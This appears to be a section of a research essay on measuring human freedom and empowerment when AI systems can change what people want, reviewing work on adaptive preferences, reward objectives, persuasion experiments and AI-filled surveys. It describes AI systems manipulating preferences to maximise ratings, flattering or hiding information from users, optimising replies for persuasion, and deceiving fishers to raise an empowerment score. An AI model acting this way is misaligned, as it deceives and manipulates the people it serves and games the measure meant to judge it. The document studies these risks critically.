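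Costella argues that a measure of freedom can use people's current preferences and still avoid this problem. If Bob, who wanted to be a doctor, now prefers farming, a measure that counts only his favourite option does not reflect the closure of the medical schools.

Costella instead counts every option that Bob could reject in a way that expresses something about him. Such an option must pass three tests against his favourite:

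- Bob can compare the two.
- He is not indifferent between them.
- At least one of the things he cares about ranks the option no lower than his favourite.

Bob now prefers farming overall, but medicine may still satisfy his wish to treat the sick better than farming does. Both careers therefore count toward his freedom, and closing the medical schools reduces it under his new preferences as well as his old ones. Costella reviews accounts of adaptive preferences by Elster and four other writers. In all of them, people who adapt may give their concerns different weights or weigh them badly, but the options still rank the same on each concern.

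This would stop the drift in the phone example, but only because it ignores each goal's weight. The treatment, the job and the law would count whether they held 95 or 4 per cent of the weight. If every goal that passes the tests counts once, the five colour schemes again outnumber the three goals that matter more.

The argument also fails when influence changes how the options rank under a given concern. Costella accepts that the argument does not cover "higher-order adaptation", in which a society shapes people's concerns themselves. One example is a woman in a conservative society who thinks a miniskirt is worse than a long dress in every respect. An AI assistant could have a similar effect just by giving people false information. If the assistant convinced Bob that doctors no longer help anyone, his wish to treat the sick would no longer be a reason to choose medicine. Medicine would no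 longer be counted, even though he cares about the same things as before.

### Which preferences should a system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI system should aim for when its actions can change what people want. In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the total of his moment-by-moment ratings will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

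Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Locks in early preferences |
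| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if they develop as they would have without the system | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
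| Privileged reward | A single set that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximising real-time reward. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is more like maximising final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models flatter people or hide information from them.

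Serving someone's initial preferences can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

ParetoUD requires that a system leave the person at least as well off as they would be without it, judged by every set of preferences they could come to have. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects one that no other improves on. The condition can be very restrictive. In the phone example, if the weight on appearance could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.60, the system cannot move the woman from A to B, because she would be worse off by the preferences she might acquire, or from B to A, because she would be worse off by the preferences she started with. The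 condition rules out more ways of helping her when the system could change her preferences more easily.

These objectives specify what a system should pursue, but anyone who chooses a goal prior faces a similar choice. Repeating a survey every year corresponds to real-time reward, and keeping the first survey to initial reward. Weighting all goals equally resembles a privileged reward, because the designer decides in advance that equal weights are right.

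### How much AI systems change people's minds

Even a writing tool can influence its user's opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In most conditions, a language model tried to persuade each participant of a position on one of 707 political issues, in a conversation averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 raised agreement by about 12 points compared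 with a control group. In a follow-up to one experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that developers can train for persuasion directly. They built a model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. A company that used an endogenous prior as a training target could similarly optimise for persuasion without intending to.

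AI systems seem able to persuade people more effectively than professional persuaders can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with five groups of human persuaders, including professional political canvassers, in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. The AI systems changed political attitudes more than the human experts did.

AI persuasion can affect attitudes and behaviour differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign, while support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. Across the 15 conditions of the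 first experiment, the effects on attitudes and on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05), although with so few conditions a true correlation of about 0.5 would also fit the data.

The additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition. A prior based on behaviour would still count them as a change in what people want. Suppose 20 out of 100 people would sign each of two petitions, so each cause gets half the weight. If an assistant promotes one of them and 40 people sign it, that cause's weight rises to two thirds, even if nobody cares about it more than before.

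### Opinions and goals

None of these experiments measured how much weight people give to goals such as health or free time. A tenant may turn against rent control because a chatbot says it reduces the housing supply, but still want an affordable home just as much. This change of mind would affect a prior based on support for policies, such as one using Gilens's polls, but should have much less effect on a prior based on broad aspects of life, like those in the 2011 survey of Americans.

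The persuasion studies therefore show that AI systems can change opinions and actions in a few minutes, but not that they can shift half the weight in a goal prior, as in the phone example. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different assistants and asking them the trade-off questions from the 2011 survey before and after several months of use.

Evidence from ordinary use covers values more directly but has no control group. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated whether each conversation could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to do so, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had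 severe potential to distort value judgements, as when someone relied on Claude to settle moral questions for them.

Signs that such distortion had actually happened were rarer:

| Type of distortion | Share of conversations with signs that it happened | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actions | 0.018% | 270 |
| Value judgements | None detected | 0 |

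Finding no distorted value judgements is weak evidence that people's values stayed the same. The method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the person recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had gradually changed would have had no reason to complain.

In a separate analysis of conversations that people had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. A developer who treated these ratings as evidence of what people want could therefore reward the influence that an empowerment measure ought to detect. Such conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. The study could not establish why, but one possible reason is that different people were giving ratings.

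### Surveys that machines fill in

AI can distort an elicited prior without changing anyone's mind, because some of the answers may not come from people. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model when paid to summarise text. Benjamin and colleagues recruited people for their newer well-being survey from the same website. Multiple-choice questions give people less reason to use a chatbot than writing tasks do, so the share in that survey was probably lower. But people can also automate a whole questionnaire. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed nearly all the attention checks that survey companies use to catch careless or automated answers.

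The effect on the weights depends on how far the machine's answers differ from people's. For example, when people and GPT-4o invented ways to pass the time in a room, relaxation and household activities made up 32 per cent of people's answers and 3 per cent of the model's. If one in five of the human answers had secretly come from the model, the measured share for people would have been about 26 per cent. A person who could reach every goal and then lost all of these activities would appear to lose 0.44 bits instead of 0.56.

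If the company being assessed also makes the model that fills in the questionnaires, its product would help set the weights used to judge the company. Interviewing people face to face would mostly prevent this, but would cost far more. Even when every respondent is a person, an AI interviewer can influence the answers through its follow-up questions. Anthropic's interviews about people's hopes for AI carried this risk, since Claude asked the questions and sorted the answers.

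### Keeping the weights out of reach

A designer can prevent the drift by freezing the prior. With the original weights, the woman under arrangement A still scores 0.24 after a year of talk about her phone. The 2011 survey is useful here because it predates AI chatbots. But frozen weights don't reflect changes of mind made for good reasons, or the ordinary changes in attitudes that make any survey go out of date. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, and goes on encouraging them.

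The date of the survey also matters. If the designer first surveys the woman after her assistant has influenced her, freezing the prior keeps the 0.60 on appearance.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that an observer's prior over goals is fixed before an interaction starts and does not depend on the AI system's policy. They assume this to define goal revelation over a single stretch of interaction, during which the goal stays the same. Where records of past interactions exist, they also allow the prior to come from how often people pursued each goal.

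A similar rule for scoring weights would stop a system from gaining by persuasion within one stretch, but not across several. Suppose each stretch lasts a month and uses weights from a survey taken at its start. If the assistant shifts 0.05 of the weight onto appearance each month, that weight goes from 0.05 to 0.60 in eleven months. The score stays constant within each month but rises by 0.04 with each new survey, going from 0.24 to 0.68. To prevent this, the designer would have to take the weights from people the system could not have influenced in earlier months either.

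People who rarely use AI could provide such weights. Suppose the weight on appearance rises from 0.05 to 0.15 among people who resemble the woman but have no assistant. With their weights, she scores 0.32, which suggests that 0.08 of the 0.44 rise came from ordinary changes in taste and 0.36 from her assistant. This works only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and people who avoid AI may differ in age, income and outlook. They also talk to people who use AI and read AI-written text, so their preferences may shift too, which would make the assistant's effect look smaller than it is.

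Random assignment would remove the first problem. A company could delay a new feature for a random tenth of its users and survey both groups, much as the persuasion experiments used control groups. Spillovers between the groups would remain, and the comparison would measure only the effect of that feature, not of AI in general.

A designer could also estimate what each person would have wanted without the system. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural evolution of someone's preferences. Unlike a frozen prior, it lets people change with age and experience. In terms of goal weights, it gives

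$$p^{0}_t(g) = \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{system inactive})\; p_{\theta}(g),$$

where $\theta$ is a state of mind the person might be in and $p_{\theta}(g)$ is the weight they would give to goal $g$ in that state.

"Inactive" is hard to define for a system that many people already rely on. For a single recommendation feed, it might mean showing posts by date. For AI assistants as a whole, it would mean imagining a society without them. Preferences in that society would also have no special authority, because advertising, propaganda and poverty would still shape them. If a woman learns from an assistant that her illness is treatable and then wants treatment, this method would give her new goal too little weight.

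### The freedom to change one's mind

A designer could measure whether people can revise their preferences, instead of trying to find the right ones. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, argues that freedom matters partly because it helps people improve their preferences through learning. Having options teaches people about themselves and makes them better at judging and choosing. A goal set could therefore include goals such as hearing the case against one's own view or switching to a different assistant.

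Adding such a goal may not be enough if the prior still drifts. Suppose the designer reserves 0.2 of the weight for the woman's ability to reconsider what she wants, and her capability for this falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as her assistant starts to filter what she reads. If the other weights drift as before, her score still rises from 0.37 to 0.56, because the drift adds more than the loss takes away. The score would fall only if the ability to reconsider held more than about 0.35 of the weight. But if the designer also freezes the other weights, her score drops from 0.37 to 0.21, a loss of 0.81 bits.

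Making goals easy to revise is not always good for people. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her get healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If the assistant holds her to her first instruction, she can't change her mind, but if it gives in, she can't commit to a plan. A measure that rewarded only revision would always score giving in higher.

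### Are uninformed priors immune?

Equal weights and simplicity weights do not depend on what people want, so a system cannot raise the score by changing their wants. With equal weight per goal, the woman scores 0.70 under arrangement A whether she cares about her phone or about the local law. A system could still add trivial goals to the list, as in the example of the repainted buses. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the list from a language model, and that list could also change if AI-written text makes up a growing share of the model's training data.

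However, weighting goals equally does not detect manipulation of what people want. Suppose an assistant talks a woman out of ever applying for a job. Her attainment capability score stays the same, which correctly reflects that she could still get the job but does not capture why she no longer tries. *Who's in Charge?*, by contrast, counts people as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate or if their judgements and actions do not fit their own values, even if they have lost no capacity.

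An AI system could also raise the score by misleading people. Heitzig and Potham expect that a system pursuing their objective might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate ones would make people's goals harder to reach. They mention dilemmas and coordination problems, where people acting on correct expectations can bring about a bad outcome for everyone.

Suppose a group of fishers would all do better if everyone kept to a catch limit, but each expects the others to break it, so breaks it too. An AI system falsely tells each of them that the others will report anyone who cheats. They all keep to the limit, and fish stocks recover. If each fisher's chance of earning a living rises from 0.4 to 0.8, that goal's contribution to the sum behind individual power rises from 0.16 to 0.64 at $\zeta = 2$. The score would rise under equal weights and under any elicited prior that gave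 the goal some weight.

Unlike the woman with the phone, the fishers can do more than before. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when they increased people's power overall. But the fishers did not agree to the deception, and it could fail as soon as one of them cheats and nobody reports it. They might also have agreed on real inspections if they had known the truth.

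Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and the system's model of that behaviour. This would discourage the lie about reporting and encourage the system to share its information. It would not correct errors in the system's model. It also covers only beliefs about how other people will behave, so the system could still mislead people about a medicine or a law if doing so raised the score.

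The system would have a reason to be open about its own future behaviour. Heitzig and Potham prove, for a single rational person, that their system never does worse by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around it. So the same objective can give the system a reason to be honest about itself while deceiving someone about other people.

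### Learning or manipulation?

A measure that ignored all AI influence would also have to ignore education. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people can be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A woman who learns about her legal rights may come to want things she had never considered. Suppose this lowers the weight on her phone's appearance from 0.60 to 0.05. Under arrangement A, her score then falls from 0.68 to 0.24, although she can still do everything she could before and now understands her rights better. A company judged by an endogenous prior would therefore have a reason not to tell her about those rights.

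On the other hand, a measure that accepts every change of mind would let an AI system set the standard for judging its own effects. Carroll and colleagues show that the mathematics alone cannot separate legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. If the story in the conspiracy example is changed but its structure is kept, the same influence can seem desirable. A designer therefore needs another way to test whether influence is legitimate.

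Accuracy is one possible test. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a rule against false claims would exclude some of the influence. But a chatbot can mislead people with true statements by leaving out contrary evidence. It can also give people accurate information they did not want, such as constant updates on what their neighbours earn.

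Another test is whether people approve of the influence once they know about it. *Who's in Charge?* found that some people regretted sending messages Claude had drafted because the words did not feel like their own. But most people who had adopted false beliefs during their conversations still believed them and expressed no regret, so approval afterwards may be a sign that the manipulation worked.

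Asking people beforehand avoids this. Someone might want an assistant to challenge their eating habits but leave their religion alone, and a survey could record this along with their other goals. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly express such preferences about influence, and suggest extending it so that people can judge a change from one set of preferences to another. The designer would need to ask before the assistant has much influence, because the assistant could also change which kinds of influence people accept.
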